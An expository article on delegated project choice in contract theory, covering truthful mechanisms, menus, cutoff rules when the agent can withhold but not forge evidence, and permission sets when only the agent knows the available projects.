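# Choosing a project on an informed agent's advice: asymmetric information and contract design

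## The choice problem and why asking the agent is not enough

Delegated project choice is a problem in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties who know different things. A principal must choose one of several projects and live with the consequences. An agent knows what the projects are worth but has its own preferences among them. Principals include a regulator ruling on a firm's merger plans and a health service that relies on doctors to choose treatments. The literature goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1978 doctoral thesis, which *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) lists first in its recommended reading for economists and computer scientists.

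A company's head office can fund one of two investments, a production line or a warehouse, and only the division manager knows what each would return. On a scale from 0 to 1, the line would be worth 0.9 to the company and 0.3 to the manager, while the warehouse would be worth 0.4 to the company and 0.7 to the manager, perhaps because it comes with more staff. When head office asks which investment is better for the company, the manager names the warehouse. Asking for estimates of both returns and promising to fund the higher one doesn't help, because the manager can report any pair of numbers that ranks the warehouse first.

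### The model

There are $N$ projects, and the principal must choose exactly one. Project $i$ gives the principal $v_i$ and the agent $u_i$. The agent sees all these numbers, but the principal knows only the probability distribution they come from. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2023) studies the version in which each pair $(v_i, u_i)$ is drawn independently from one common distribution, although $v_i$ and $u_i$ may be related within a pair.

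The principal first announces a mechanism, a rule that assigns a project to each possible report from the agent. The agent then observes the payoffs and reports to the principal, the rule determines the project, and both sides receive their payoffs. For now, neither side pays the other.

All of this assumes commitment, meaning that the principal can stick to the rule even when it would gain by breaking it. Suppose head office announces that it will fund the warehouse only if its return reaches 0.6. The manager then documents a return of 0.5 for the warehouse and 0.2 for the line. Head office would now prefer to fund the warehouse anyway, and a manager who expects such exceptions has no reason to take the 0.6 threshold seriously.

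Formally, a mechanism $d$ takes a report $(\hat v, \hat u)$ of everybody's payoffs from every project and returns one project. It is truthful, or incentive compatible, if the agent never gains by misreporting:

$$u_{d(v,u)} \ge u_{d(\hat v,\hat u)} \quad \text{for all true payoffs } (v,u) \text{ and all reports } (\hat v,\hat u).$$

### Why truthful rules are the only ones to study

Companies rarely ask a manager to list every payoff. They use application forms, shortlists, committee meetings and vetoes. The revelation principle makes it possible to find the best rule without searching through all of these. If a principal can achieve an outcome with any rule, it can achieve the same outcome with one that simply asks for the agent's information and gives the agent no reason to lie.

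*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, sets out the proof roughly as follows. Under any rule, an agent whose private information is $t$ sends the message $m(t)$ that serves it best. The principal can replace the rule with a form on which the agent reports $t$, and promise to feed $m(t)$ into the old rule on the agent's behalf. Reporting $t'$ instead would have the same effect as sending $m(t')$ under the old rule. The agent could have sent that message then but chose $m(t)$, so it has no reason to report $t'$ now. Honesty is therefore a best reply, and the outcome is the same as under the old rule. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives a version with many agents and a mediator who works out each person's lies for them.

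The proof assumes that an agent with information $t$ could have sent the message $m(t')$. If the principal demands documents, the agent cannot make some claims, and this step can fail. Goel and Hann-Caruthers repair it with a condition from Green and Laffont. If an agent in state A can pose as being in state B, and an agent in state B can pose as being in state C, then the agent in state A must be able to pose as being in state C directly. An agent that can understate a project's value but never overstate it meets this condition, because any value below an understated one is also below the true value.

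### First best, second best and two kinds of loss

If the principal knew everything the agent knows, it would pick the project with the highest $v_i$. The first best is its expected payoff in that case, $\mathbb{E}[\max_i v_i]$. The second best is the highest expected payoff the principal can get from a truthful mechanism when it lacks the agent's information.

The gap between the principal's first-best payoff and what it actually gets is the principal's loss. The welfare loss is something else, namely the fall in the two parties' combined payoff compared with the first best. In the head-office case the first best is the production line, with a combined payoff of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The manager's advice leads to the warehouse and a combined 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. So the principal's loss is 0.5. The manager is better off by 0.4 of that, and the remaining 0.1 is welfare loss, which nobody receives.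 (When the principal can pay the agent, what the agent keeps because of its private knowledge goes by the name of information rent.)

The welfare loss can be negative. If the manager valued the warehouse at 0.9, the combined payoff from bad advice would be 1.3, above the first best's 1.2. This can happen because the first best is defined by the principal's interest alone, so an owner and an outside economist may well disagree about how bad a given rule is.

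In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at \$0 or \$80 and a buyer values it at \$100 or \$20. Each value is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Myerson looks for the plan that trades most often while treating the two sides alike and keeping both honest and willing to take part. Under that plan, the two miss a mutually beneficial trade one time in twelve. Each missed trade wastes \$20 that neither side receives, even though the buyer can pay the seller.

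### Every rule collapses into a menu

Suppose the principal can't pay the agent, the agent can report anything it likes, and the rule is deterministic, so a given report always leads to the same project. Then every mechanism amounts to fixing a set of projects and letting the agent choose its favourite.

For any mechanism $d$, let $S$ be the set of projects that it selects after at least one possible report. The agent can make any report whatever the true payoffs are, so it can have any project in $S$ and nothing outside $S$. It therefore obtains the project in $S$ with the highest $u_i$. Conversely, a principal can turn any set $S$ into a mechanism by asking the agent to name a member of it.

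Asking the agent about $v_i$ does not help the principal. However many questions head office asks, it has only three rules to choose from: fund the line, fund the warehouse, or let the manager decide. Reports about $v_i$ could matter only when the agent is exactly indifferent between two projects, since it then loses nothing by letting the principal's interest break the tie. Such ties have probability zero when payoffs are continuously distributed.

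Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, derive this result from the taxation principle. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, explain why it holds in Holmström's original model, where the agent announces a state of the world and the principal has promised a decision for each announcement. The agent can reach every decision in the rule's range by choosing what to announce, so designing the rule is equivalent to designing its range. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, start from the same reduction. The Academy's paper recounts a related, famous result by Gibbard and Satterthwaite on choices by groups. They found that, in quite general environments, dictatorship is the only rule under which honesty is always each person's best strategy. With a single informed agent, the agent is the dictator, and the principal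 decides only which decisions the agent can choose from.

### One half against two thirds

How much does this cost? Let there be two projects, with $v_1, v_2, u_1, u_2$ all independent and uniform on $[0,1]$.

If the principal fixes either project $i$ in advance, it expects $\mathbb{E}[v_i] = 1/2$. If it lets the agent choose, the agent picks the project with the higher $u_i$. That comparison carries no information about $v_1$ or $v_2$, so the principal again expects 1/2. These are the only deterministic rules. A fully informed principal would get the larger of $v_1$ and $v_2$. The probability that both lie below $x$ is $x^2$, so the larger one has density $2x$ and mean $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = 2/3$.

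| Rule | Principal | Agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed project | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Agent chooses | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |
| First best | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 |

The principal loses 1/6 under both feasible rules. When the agent chooses, the agent gains that 1/6 and total welfare does not fall, whereas fixing a project reduces total welfare by the full 1/6. A principal who cares even slightly about the agent's payoff should therefore let the agent choose.

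Adding projects widens the gap between the payoffs of an informed and an uninformed principal. With $N$ projects, the first best rises to $N/(N+1)$, while every menu still yields 1/2, the same as choosing a project at random, even though the agent has studied every project. With nine projects, an informed principal would get 0.9.

Choosing at random doesn't help the principal here. A random rule replaces the menu of projects with a menu of lotteries over projects, but the agent's ranking of lotteries depends only on the $u_i$, which in this example are unrelated to the $v_i$. In other settings, randomness can help. With three projects, a principal can offer a choice between the line for certain and a coin flip between the other two. The agent's answer then depends on how strongly it prefers one project to another, which a menu without lotteries cannot reveal. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional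 World* (Kleiner, 2025) uses the related idea that if the agent dislikes risk, a riskier outcome can substitute for a payment from the agent to the principal. The menu result therefore has to be restricted to deterministic rules, although the figure of 1/2 also holds for random ones.

### When the agent's taste is itself informative

Goel and Hann-Caruthers state the negative result too broadly. They write that if payoffs are independent and identically distributed across projects, all mechanisms give the principal $\mathbb{E}[v_i]$, so it may as well choose at random. Independence across projects means that the line's payoffs carry no information about the warehouse's. The result also requires independence within a project, so that how much the agent likes the warehouse carries no information about its value to the company.

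The size of the correction is easy to work out for two projects. Write $F(u)$ for the probability that a project gives the agent less than $u$. If the agent chooses, project 1 goes ahead when $u_2 < u_1$, which for a given $u_1$ has probability $F(u_1)$. By symmetry the principal expects $2\,\mathbb{E}[v_1 F(u_1)]$. Since $F(u_1)$ averages 1/2, this exceeds the payoff from a fixed project by

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(v_1, F(u_1)\big).$$

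When $v_1$ and $u_1$ are independent, the covariance is zero and the claim holds. If projects that the agent ranks high tend to be good for the principal too, letting the agent choose beats any fixed project. Suppose that, for each project separately, the manager's payoff equals the company's with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise an independent uniform draw. Delegation then yields $1/2 + \lambda/6$. At $\lambda = 1/2$ this is 7/12, halfway between the 1/2 from a fixed project and the first best of 2/3.

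Goel and Hann-Caruthers themselves give a counterexample in which each project's payoffs to the principal and the agent are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. A fixed project gives the principal 0 on average. Letting the agent choose between two projects gives the principal $\rho/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $0.56\rho$. The first best is about 0.56, so delegation captures a share $\rho$ of what the principal would get with full information. If $\rho$ is negative, the agent's favourite is worse than average for the principal, and a fixed project is the better choice.

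This takes little commitment, because a principal with reason to think the agent's favourite project is better than average will want to approve it anyway. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, build a theory of hierarchies on this observation. In one version of their model, only two projects are worth considering. One is worth something to the principal, and one, perhaps the same one, is worth something to the agent. All the others are bad enough that an uninformed principal would not risk picking a project itself. Suppose the principal's good project is worth 10 and there is a 60% chance that it is also the agent's. Approving whatever an informed agent proposes then brings the principal 6 on average, while doing nothing brings 0. The principal keeps the formal right to decide but approves the agent's proposal, so the agent has the real authority.

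Correlation within each project is no guarantee either, though, if the projects differ in ways that the agent cares about. Khodabakhsh and colleagues assume that $u_i = v_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is a bias that the principal knows. Their example is a firm buying equipment for a specialist. The firm cares about quality minus price and the specialist only about quality, so the bias towards each machine is its price. Within every project the two payoffs now move together perfectly. Take two machines with $v_1$ and $v_2$ independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the specialist have an extra bias $b$ (between 0 and 1) towards the second. The specialist makes the wrong choice for the firm only when the first machine is better by less than $b$, and the firm's expected payoff comes to

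$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{b^2}{2} + \frac{b^3}{3}.$$

A bias of 0.1 barely lowers the firm's payoff, from 0.667 to 0.662. A bias of 0.5 lowers it to 0.583. At a bias of 1, the specialist always takes the second machine, and the payoff is back at 1/2.

With many projects, the principal can end up with a tiny fraction of the first best. In another example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, each of $n$ projects is worth just under 1 to the principal with probability $1/n$ and otherwise nothing, while the bias towards project $i$ is $i$. The biases are at least one unit apart, which is more than any difference in value, so the agent always takes the highest-numbered project on the menu. With ten projects, the principal gets about 0.10 from every menu, against a first best of about 0.65. With a hundred projects, it gets 0.01 against 0.63. So the head office has to know why its manager is enthusiastic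 about a project before relying on that enthusiasm. If the manager always wants the most expensive item on the list, asking for it is very weak evidence that the item is valuable to the head office.

### Not knowing the payoffs and not knowing the options

So far the principal has known which projects exist and lacked only their payoffs. Armstrong and Vickers, whose draft became a much-cited article in 2010, reverse this. In their model the principal can verify both parties' payoffs from the project the agent proposes, but can't see which other projects the agent could have proposed. The manager in this situation describes the warehouse truthfully but never mentions a cheap lease on a nearby building that would have suited the company better. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), the agent likewise decides which of its available projects to propose.

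The difference affects what threats can do. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) begins with a benchmark in which the principal knows which options are available but needs the agent to hand them over. It is then optimal for the principal to threaten to do whatever is worst for the agent unless the agent reports every available option. The agent reports them all, provided that the principal's favourite leaves it no worse off than the punishment would. A principal that doesn't know the full list can't tell when to carry out the threat, so the agent can again withhold options safely.

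The negative result assumes that the agent can lie without penalty and that there are no payments, no checks and only one decision. A principal can try to change any of these conditions. It can demand evidence, which an agent may withhold but not forge, and allow a project only if its documented value reaches a cutoff. If it can verify what the agent proposes, it can refuse anything outside a permission set fixed in advance. It can also pay the agent to be honest, or audit some of the claims. If it faces many similar decisions, it can link them, for instance by limiting how often the manager may call a warehouse the best investment. Kleiner credits Jackson and Sonnenschein with proving that linking independent decisions brings the principal's payoff arbitrarily close to the first best as the number of decisions grows.

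## Evidence the agent can withhold but not forge

A principal who demands evidence limits how the agent can lie. In Goel and Hann-Caruthers's example, a technology firm wants to hire a programmer, but its hiring committee prefers candidates with good social skills. The firm asks for certificates of coding skill. The committee can make a strong coder look mediocre by leaving a certificate out of the file, but it can't produce a certificate that a weak coder never earned.

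Under the no-overselling constraint, if the true values to the principal are $v$, the agent may report any $\hat v$ with $\hat v_i \le v_i$ for every project $i$. It can still report anything about its own payoffs $u$, since no document shows how much the agent would enjoy a project.

### Why honesty is still enough

The principal can still restrict attention to truthful rules, because the no-overselling assumption meets the condition on chains of lies from the previous section. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced this condition, which is called the nested range condition.

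Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, goes through Green and Laffont's example of what happens when the condition fails. In a company version of the example, a project is poor, fair or good, and the manager can inflate its grade by one step. Every manager wants funding, but head office wants to fund only the fair and good projects. It can do this by funding only projects reported as good, because managers of fair projects will inflate their grade and managers of poor ones can't reach "good". No rule under which managers report truthfully gives the same result, because it would have to fund projects reported as fair, and managers of poor projects would then report theirs as fair.

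Strausz's repair is to treat the document as part of the outcome. The manager of a fair project admits that it is fair, and head office funds it on condition that the manager hands over the paperwork for "good", which the manager of a poor project can't provide. Without some such repair, even finding the best rule is computationally hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two outcomes and agents who all want the same thing, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the nested range condition may be too restrictive, so it is convenient that the condition holds when managers can't oversell their projects.

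### Table mechanisms

Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the truthful rules under no overselling all have one form, which they call a table mechanism. For each list of reported values $v$ there is a set $f(v)$ of projects "on the table", and the agent gets its favourite from that set. The set is never empty, and it can only grow as values rise:

$$v \le v' \;\Rightarrow\; f(v) \subseteq f(v').$$

Such a rule is truthful because understating a value can only rule out projects, and lying about $u$ can only get the agent a project other than its favourite.

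For the converse, take any truthful rule and let $f(v)$ be the set of projects the agent can get with some permitted report when the true values are $v$. The honest report is always permitted, so $f(v)$ isn't empty. The agent can claim any $u$, so $f(v)$ doesn't depend on $u$. When values rise, every permitted report stays permitted, so $f(v)$ can only grow. Honesty must give the agent its favourite project in $f(v)$, since otherwise the agent would switch to a report that does.

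Every truthful rule has a default project, which is available whatever the agent documents. Some project must be available even when the agent documents nothing, and further evidence can only add to the available projects.

The growth requirement also prevents head office from achieving the first best. Head office would like to rule out the warehouse whenever the documents show a higher return for the production line. But the manager would then leave the line's documents out of the file, so a good result for one project can never count against another.

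Head office can make the line the default and allow the warehouse only with a documented return of at least 0.5. In the running example, the warehouse is worth 0.4 to the company, so it is not allowed and the company gets the line, worth 0.9. If head office had made the warehouse the default instead, the manager would have taken it.

### With two projects, a cutoff is enough

If project 2 is the default, a table mechanism only has to specify when project 1 is also on the table. This rule could depend on both projects' values in a complicated way, but Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the principal loses nothing by using a cutoff mechanism, which puts project 1 on the table exactly when $v_1 \ge c$.

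Start from any table mechanism and let $c$ be the highest number $x$ for which project 1 is off the table when both projects are worth $x$. Now compare the original rule with a cutoff at $c$. (Exact ties with $c$ have probability zero when values are continuously distributed.)

| True values | On the table, original rule | On the table, cutoff rule | Effect of the switch on the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
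| Both below $c$ | 2 | 2 | None |
| $v_1 < c \le v_2$ | 2, perhaps 1 | 2 | None or a gain, since 2 is better |
| $v_2 < c \le v_1$ | 2, perhaps 1 | 1 and 2 | None or a gain, since 1 is better |
| Both above $c$ | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | None |

The first and last rows follow from the growth requirement. If project 1 is unavailable at $(x, x)$, it is also unavailable at any pair of lower values, and if it is available at $(x, x)$, it is also available at any pair of higher values. The switch doesn't hurt at any pair of values, so it can't hurt on average.

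It remains to find the best $c$. Putting project 1 on the table matters only if the agent prefers it, and then the principal gains $v_1 - v_2$. At the best cutoff the average gain is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v_1 - v_2)\,\mathbf{1}\{u_1 \ge u_2\} \,\big|\, v_1 = c\big] = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c = \mathbb{E}[v_2 \mid v_1 = c,\; u_1 \ge u_2].$$

The cutoff is the default's average value when the agent prefers the other project. If $v$ and $u$ are independent, the agent's preference gives no information about $v_2$, so the cutoff is the mean, $\mathbb{E}[v_2]$. For unusual joint distributions, the equation can have several solutions, and the principal then has to compare them.

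A principal might instead want to pick the better project as often as possible, regardless of the size of the difference. The same four cases show that a cutoff is still optimal, and under independence it moves to the median. Suppose returns follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a few projects do very well and the median is 0.69. A project documented at 0.8 beats the default 55% of the time, so this principal allows it, whereas one maximizing expected return would refuse it because the default returns 1 on average.

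### The uniform case

Let $v_1, v_2, u_1, u_2$ again be independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, so the cutoff is 1/2. Half the time, project 1 is below the cutoff and the principal gets the default, worth 1/2 on average. Otherwise, the agent is equally likely to choose project 1, which is then worth 3/4 on average, or the default, so the principal expects 5/8. The principal's overall expected payoff is 9/16.

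| Rule | Principal | Agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses freely | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| Cutoff at 1/2 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 1.146 |
| First best | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.167 |

Evidence closes three eighths of the gap between 1/2 and 2/3 in the principal's payoff, and the principal gets the better project 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The combined payoff is slightly lower than when the agent chooses freely, because the cutoff sometimes blocks a project that the agent badly wanted and that was only a little worse for the principal. Of the principal's remaining loss of 5/48, the agent gets 4/48 and nobody gets the other 1/48.

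This rule is more attractive than its modest gain suggests, because the principal needs evidence only on the chosen project, and none if the agent takes the default. The principal can name a default project and a cutoff. The agent then either takes the default or proposes another project with proof that its value clears the cutoff. The agent ends up with its favourite among the allowed projects, just as it would if it had documented every project. This works because a project's admission depends only on its own value. More complicated table mechanisms, in which evidence on one project helps to admit another, would need evidence on more than one project.

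The principal also doesn't need commitment here, at least with two projects. If the manager proposes the warehouse with a documented return of 0.6, head office wants to approve it because it expects the default to be worth 0.5. If the documented return is 0.4, head office wants to refuse. If the manager asks for the default, head office has no reason to overrule the request, since a project the manager didn't propose is worth only 0.42 on average.

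### Agents with similar preferences

According to the ally principle, a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. The formula for $c$ suggests why. If the agent tends to like what is good for the principal, its preference for project 1 is evidence that the default is worth less to the principal, so the principal should accept a lower $v_1$.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers check this for two projects whose payoffs $(v_i, u_i)$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The cutoff then solves

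$$c\,\Phi(tc) + t\,\varphi(tc) = 0, \qquad t = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. They prove that $c$ falls as $\rho$ rises. Solving the equation for a few correlations gives the following figures, where the first best is 0.56 throughout.

| Correlation | Cutoff | Chance that project 1 is on the table | Principal's payoff | Best payoff without evidence |
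|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 37% | 0.068 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 63% | 0.350 | 0.282 |
| 0.9 | −1.31 | 91% | 0.509 | 0.508 |

Evidence helps the principal most when the agent's enthusiasm is uninformative. At a correlation of 0.9, demanding certificates adds only about 0.001 to the principal's payoff, so if collecting them had even a small cost, the principal would do better to trust the agent.

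The principle has been proved only for this normal case, but it also holds in other examples. In the earlier uniform example, where the manager's payoff from each project equals the company's half the time, the cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.39. The company's payoff is 0.607, compared with 0.583 if the manager chooses freely.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers also plotted the cutoff for the principal who wants the better project as often as possible. The two curves are very close but not identical, though they looked the same in the plots and Goel and Hann-Caruthers conjectured that they coincide. The cutoffs differ because one is the mean and the other the median of $v_2$ given that the agent prefers project 1, and that distribution is skewed whenever the correlation isn't zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the cutoffs are about −1.31 and −1.26.

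### More than two projects

Truthful rules are table mechanisms for any number of projects, but the proof that a cutoff is optimal covers only two. For more, Goel and Hann-Caruthers at first had just a conjecture, along with the best rule among cutoff mechanisms when all payoffs are independent and uniform. That rule has one default and the same cutoff for every other project. If two cutoffs differed, the principal's payoff would depend only on the square of the difference between them, so widening or narrowing the difference would raise it or leave it unchanged until a cutoff hit 0 or 1, which can't be optimal. The common cutoff is the solution below 1 of

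$$N(1-c)(1-c+c^N) = 1-c^N,$$

and at that cutoff the principal gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{c}{2}(c - c^N)$.

| Projects | Cutoff | Principal's payoff | First best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.605 | 0.750 |
| 9 | 0.690 | 0.726 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.990 |

Evidence lets the principal benefit from having more projects to choose from, though much less than a fully informed principal would. Without it, the payoff would be 0.5 in every row.

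The cutoff rises because the default is a liability when there are many projects. Write $s$ for $1-c$. About $Ns$ projects clear the cutoff, so the agent takes the default with probability of roughly $1/(Ns)$, which costs the principal 1/2 compared with a perfect project. Otherwise the chosen project falls short of 1 by $s/2$ on average. The total shortfall is

$$\frac{1}{2Ns} + \frac{s}{2},$$

which is smallest at $s = 1/\sqrt N$. So both the cutoff and the payoff are close to $1 - 1/\sqrt N$ for large $N$.

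With three or more projects, commitment matters again. Head office would be tempted to approve a project documented at 0.52, because that is better than the default's average of 0.5. But it has to refuse, to push the manager towards a project above 0.549.

In their September 2023 draft, Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that for large $N$ no table mechanism can give the principal more than about $1 - 1/(8\sqrt N)$, and on this basis they call the cutoff rule very close to optimal. This bound and the cutoff rule's payoff to the principal do both approach 1, but taken at face value, the bound does not rule out a rule with an eighth of the cutoff rule's shortfall.

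That room is slack in the proof. The proof already allows the principal to see every value except the default's and to offer any of the other projects. If the principal offers the best $k$, their values fall short of 1 by about $k/(2N)$ on average, and the agent takes the default about one time in $k$. The overall shortfall is then about $1/(2k) + k/(2N)$, which is again at least $1/\sqrt N$. So with many projects, even this unrealistically well-informed principal does no better than the simple cutoff, apart from terms that vanish faster than $1/\sqrt N$. The conjecture matters mainly when there are few projects, such as three or four.

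### Evidence of faults

The version that Goel and Hann-Caruthers published in 2024 covers a family of constraints on what the agent can misreport, including the reverse case of no underselling, where the agent can make a project look better than it is but not worse. For instance, a manager might be able to suppress a surveyor's report about cracks in a building but not invent the cracks. Goel and Hann-Caruthers conclude that a principal can gain significantly from finding or creating either kind of constraint.

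For two projects, the proof above carries over with the direction reversed. Reporting higher values now leaves the agent fewer projects to choose from, and the best rule lets the agent leave the default only if it can prove that the default is worth less than some cutoff. In the uniform case the cutoff is again 1/2. Below it, the default averages 1/4 and the alternative 1/2, and the agent's choice between them gives the principal 3/8 on average. Otherwise the principal keeps a default worth 3/4 on average. The overall payoff is 9/16, the same as with certificates of merit, but the agent now has to provide evidence about the project it wants to avoid instead of the one it wants.

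### When the assumption fails

Honest agents don't always have the documents to prove their case. Suppose that in the uniform example the documents for project 1 are missing with probability $q$, whatever the project is worth. The gain from evidence shrinks from 1/16 to $(1-q)/16$. Head office can't make an exception for managers who say their documents are lost, because a manager whose documents show a return of 0.2 would hide them and say the same.

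Forgery is the more serious worry. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that the classical models assume the agent either has a piece of evidence and can present it freely, or lacks it and cannot present it at all. Many real cases lie in between. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) mentions firms that use shell companies to create "paper capacity" when bidding for public contracts. In its model, understating does not reduce the agent's payoff, while each unit of overstatement reduces it by $\eta$. The assumption that the agent cannot overstate corresponds to a very large $\eta$.

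It isn't hard to add this cost to the uniform two-project example. A manager who prefers project 1 gains $u_1 - u_2$ if head office approves it, and will fake the missing value whenever $\eta(c - v_1)$ is less than that. Head office therefore ends up with project 1 whenever

$$v_1 > c - \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\eta},$$

and the evidence is least reliable exactly where the manager cares most. With $\eta = 2$, the results are as follows, counting the cost of faking against the manager.

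| Rule | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 1/2, faking impossible | 0.563 | 0.583 |
| Cutoff 1/2, faking possible | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Cutoff 2/3, faking possible | 0.559 | 0.576 |
| Approval at random, no reason to fake | 0.557 | 0.583 |

The third row shows the best cutoff when faking is possible. Head office sets a higher cutoff because it expects some inflation, and recovers most of what it lost. Under the rule in the last row, the chance of approval rises steadily from zero at a documented value of 1/4 to certainty at 3/4, a rate of 2 per unit of claimed value. The manager gains at most 1 extra from project 1, so the benefit of faking never exceeds its cost.

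So a principal who cares only about its own payoff should tolerate a little forgery here, though it gains less than 0.002 by doing so. The manager spends about 0.02 on faking under the higher cutoff, and a principal who counts that as a loss should prefer the random rule. This agrees with Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), who find in *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* that rules immune to gaming improve fairness and trust but allocate somewhat less efficiently.

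Li and Qiu's principal takes the agents' costs into account when allocating a limited number of items among competing applicants. When there are many applicants and a fair share of them can win, the best rule randomises among those near the cutoff, who would otherwise have the most to gain from inflating their claims. Li and Qiu also find that, for any given range of applicants, the principal should either completely remove the reason to inflate or accept the inflation and pick the strongest.

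None of this helps if the agent can hide the project as well as its documents. A firm can still hire a candidate who withholds a certificate, and head office can fund the production line as its default without seeing any figures. But it can't choose an option it has never heard of, such as the cheap lease. *Screening for Choice Sets* uses this difference to separate the two kinds of problem.

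## Rules on permitted projects when only the agent knows the options

Holmström's 1984 article *On the Theory of Delegation* concerns a principal who limits a single number, such as how much a manager may spend on a warehouse. Every amount is feasible, and the manager privately knows something that affects the best amount, such as future demand. Holmström mostly considers interval delegation, in which the agent may choose anything between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the best amount for the company is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and \$1 million, the manager always wants to spend \$0.1 million more than that, and the company's loss grows with the square of the error. The best ceiling is \$0.9 million, because it constrains the manager when the company's ideal amount is above \$0.8 million, and in those cases the ideal amount averages \$0.9 million. Armstrong and Vickers recount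 that Melumad and Shibano (1991) proved intervals optimal in cases like this one, where both parties' ideal amounts respond similarly to the agent's information. When they respond differently, the principal may do better to forbid a range of amounts in the middle.

A spending ceiling doesn't help with the cheap lease that the manager never mentions. In the project-choice model that Armstrong and Vickers published in 2010, only a few projects are feasible and only the agent knows which. Each is an independent draw from one distribution of payoffs. The agent gets $u$ from the project that goes ahead, and the principal gets

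$$v + \alpha u,$$

where $\alpha \ge 0$ is the weight the principal puts on the agent's interests. With $\alpha = 0$, $v$ is the principal's whole payoff, as before. With $\alpha = 1$, the principal wants the highest combined payoff. That also describes a head office that hires a manager for a fixed fee before anyone knows which projects will turn up, because a manager who expects to enjoy the job will accept a lower fee.

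The principal announces a permission set, and the agent carries out its favourite available project from that set. If no available project is permitted, none is carried out and both sides get zero. The agent never proposes a project with negative $u$, so only projects with $u \ge 0$ matter. Assuming that the principal can verify both $u$ and $v$ for the proposed project is reasonable for the profits from a merger, but less so for a manager's enjoyment of a bigger staff.

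### Why the best set has a threshold

Take all the projects that would give the agent some particular $u$, and suppose the principal permits a share $p(u)$ of them. The agent picks the permitted project with the highest $u$ and ignores $v$. The shares alone therefore determine how often the agent ends up at each level of $u$, and it makes no difference to the agent which projects make up each share. It does make a difference to the principal, who should fill each share with the projects that have the highest $v$. So for every $u$ there is a threshold $r(u)$, and the principal permits a project exactly when

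$$v \ge r(u).$$

Now consider a project on the threshold, with payoffs $(u, r(u))$. Permitting it matters only if the agent has it and likes it better than anything else it is allowed to do. In that case the principal gets $r(u) + \alpha u$ by permitting it. If the principal forbids it, the agent falls back on its next-best permitted project, or on nothing. At the best threshold, the principal is indifferent between the two:

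$$r(u) + \alpha u = W(u),$$

where $W(u)$ is the principal's expected payoff from that fallback.

$W(u)$ is easiest to follow when the number of projects has a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the usual distribution for a count of independent chance events. Knowing that the agent has one particular project then says nothing about how many others it has. Let $f(u)$ be the density of $u$, and raise $u$ by a small amount $du$. The fallback can now also come from the extra slice of projects between $u$ and $u + du$. The agent has a permitted project in that slice with probability

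$$\mu f(u)\,\Pr(v \ge r(u) \mid u)\,du.$$

If it does, it takes that project, and the principal gets the average $v$ of permitted projects at $u$, plus $\alpha u$. Otherwise the principal would have had $W(u)$, which equals $r(u) + \alpha u$. The $\alpha u$ terms cancel, so the gain is the average amount by which a permitted project exceeds the threshold. Since $W'(u) = r'(u) + \alpha$, this gives the differential equation

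$$r'(u) + \alpha = \mu f(u)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - r(u),\,0) \,\big|\, u\big], \qquad r(0) = 0.$$

The starting value is zero because an agent whose best project is worth nothing to it has nothing worse to fall back on.

For other distributions of the number of projects, Armstrong and Vickers find the same equation with a different term in place of $\mu$. If the agent has exactly $N$ projects, that term is $(N-1)/x(u)$, where $x(u)$ is the chance that a given project is forbidden or worth less than $u$ to the agent.

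### Why the principal turns down good projects

A project benefits the principal whenever $v + \alpha u$ is positive. A principal who ignored the agent's alternatives would therefore permit every project with $v \ge -\alpha u$, which Armstrong and Vickers call the naive rule. This rule is best if the agent never has more than one project. If the agent sometimes has a choice, the right-hand side of the differential equation is positive, so the gap between the two rules, $r(u) + \alpha u$, increases from zero as $u$ rises. The best rule therefore never permits a harmful project, but it forbids some beneficial ones.

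The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having. The agent may have a permitted project to propose instead, and that one is unlikely to be marginal too. The more the agent likes the forbidden project, the more alternatives rank below it, so the agent is more likely to have one that is better for the principal.

With $\alpha = 0$ the threshold rises with $u$, so a project that the manager loves has to be better for the company than one the manager merely likes. This holds even if the manager's tastes are unrelated to the company's returns, because the manager would choose a project they love over all the others, including any that are better for the company.

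This result gives one reason why companies often set a hurdle rate above their cost of capital. The company must again commit to its rule, since a manager with no permitted project may still have a decent forbidden one. The result also assumes that the agent finds projects without effort. If the agent has to search for them, the principal may even want to permit some that harm the principal, to make searching worthwhile for the agent.

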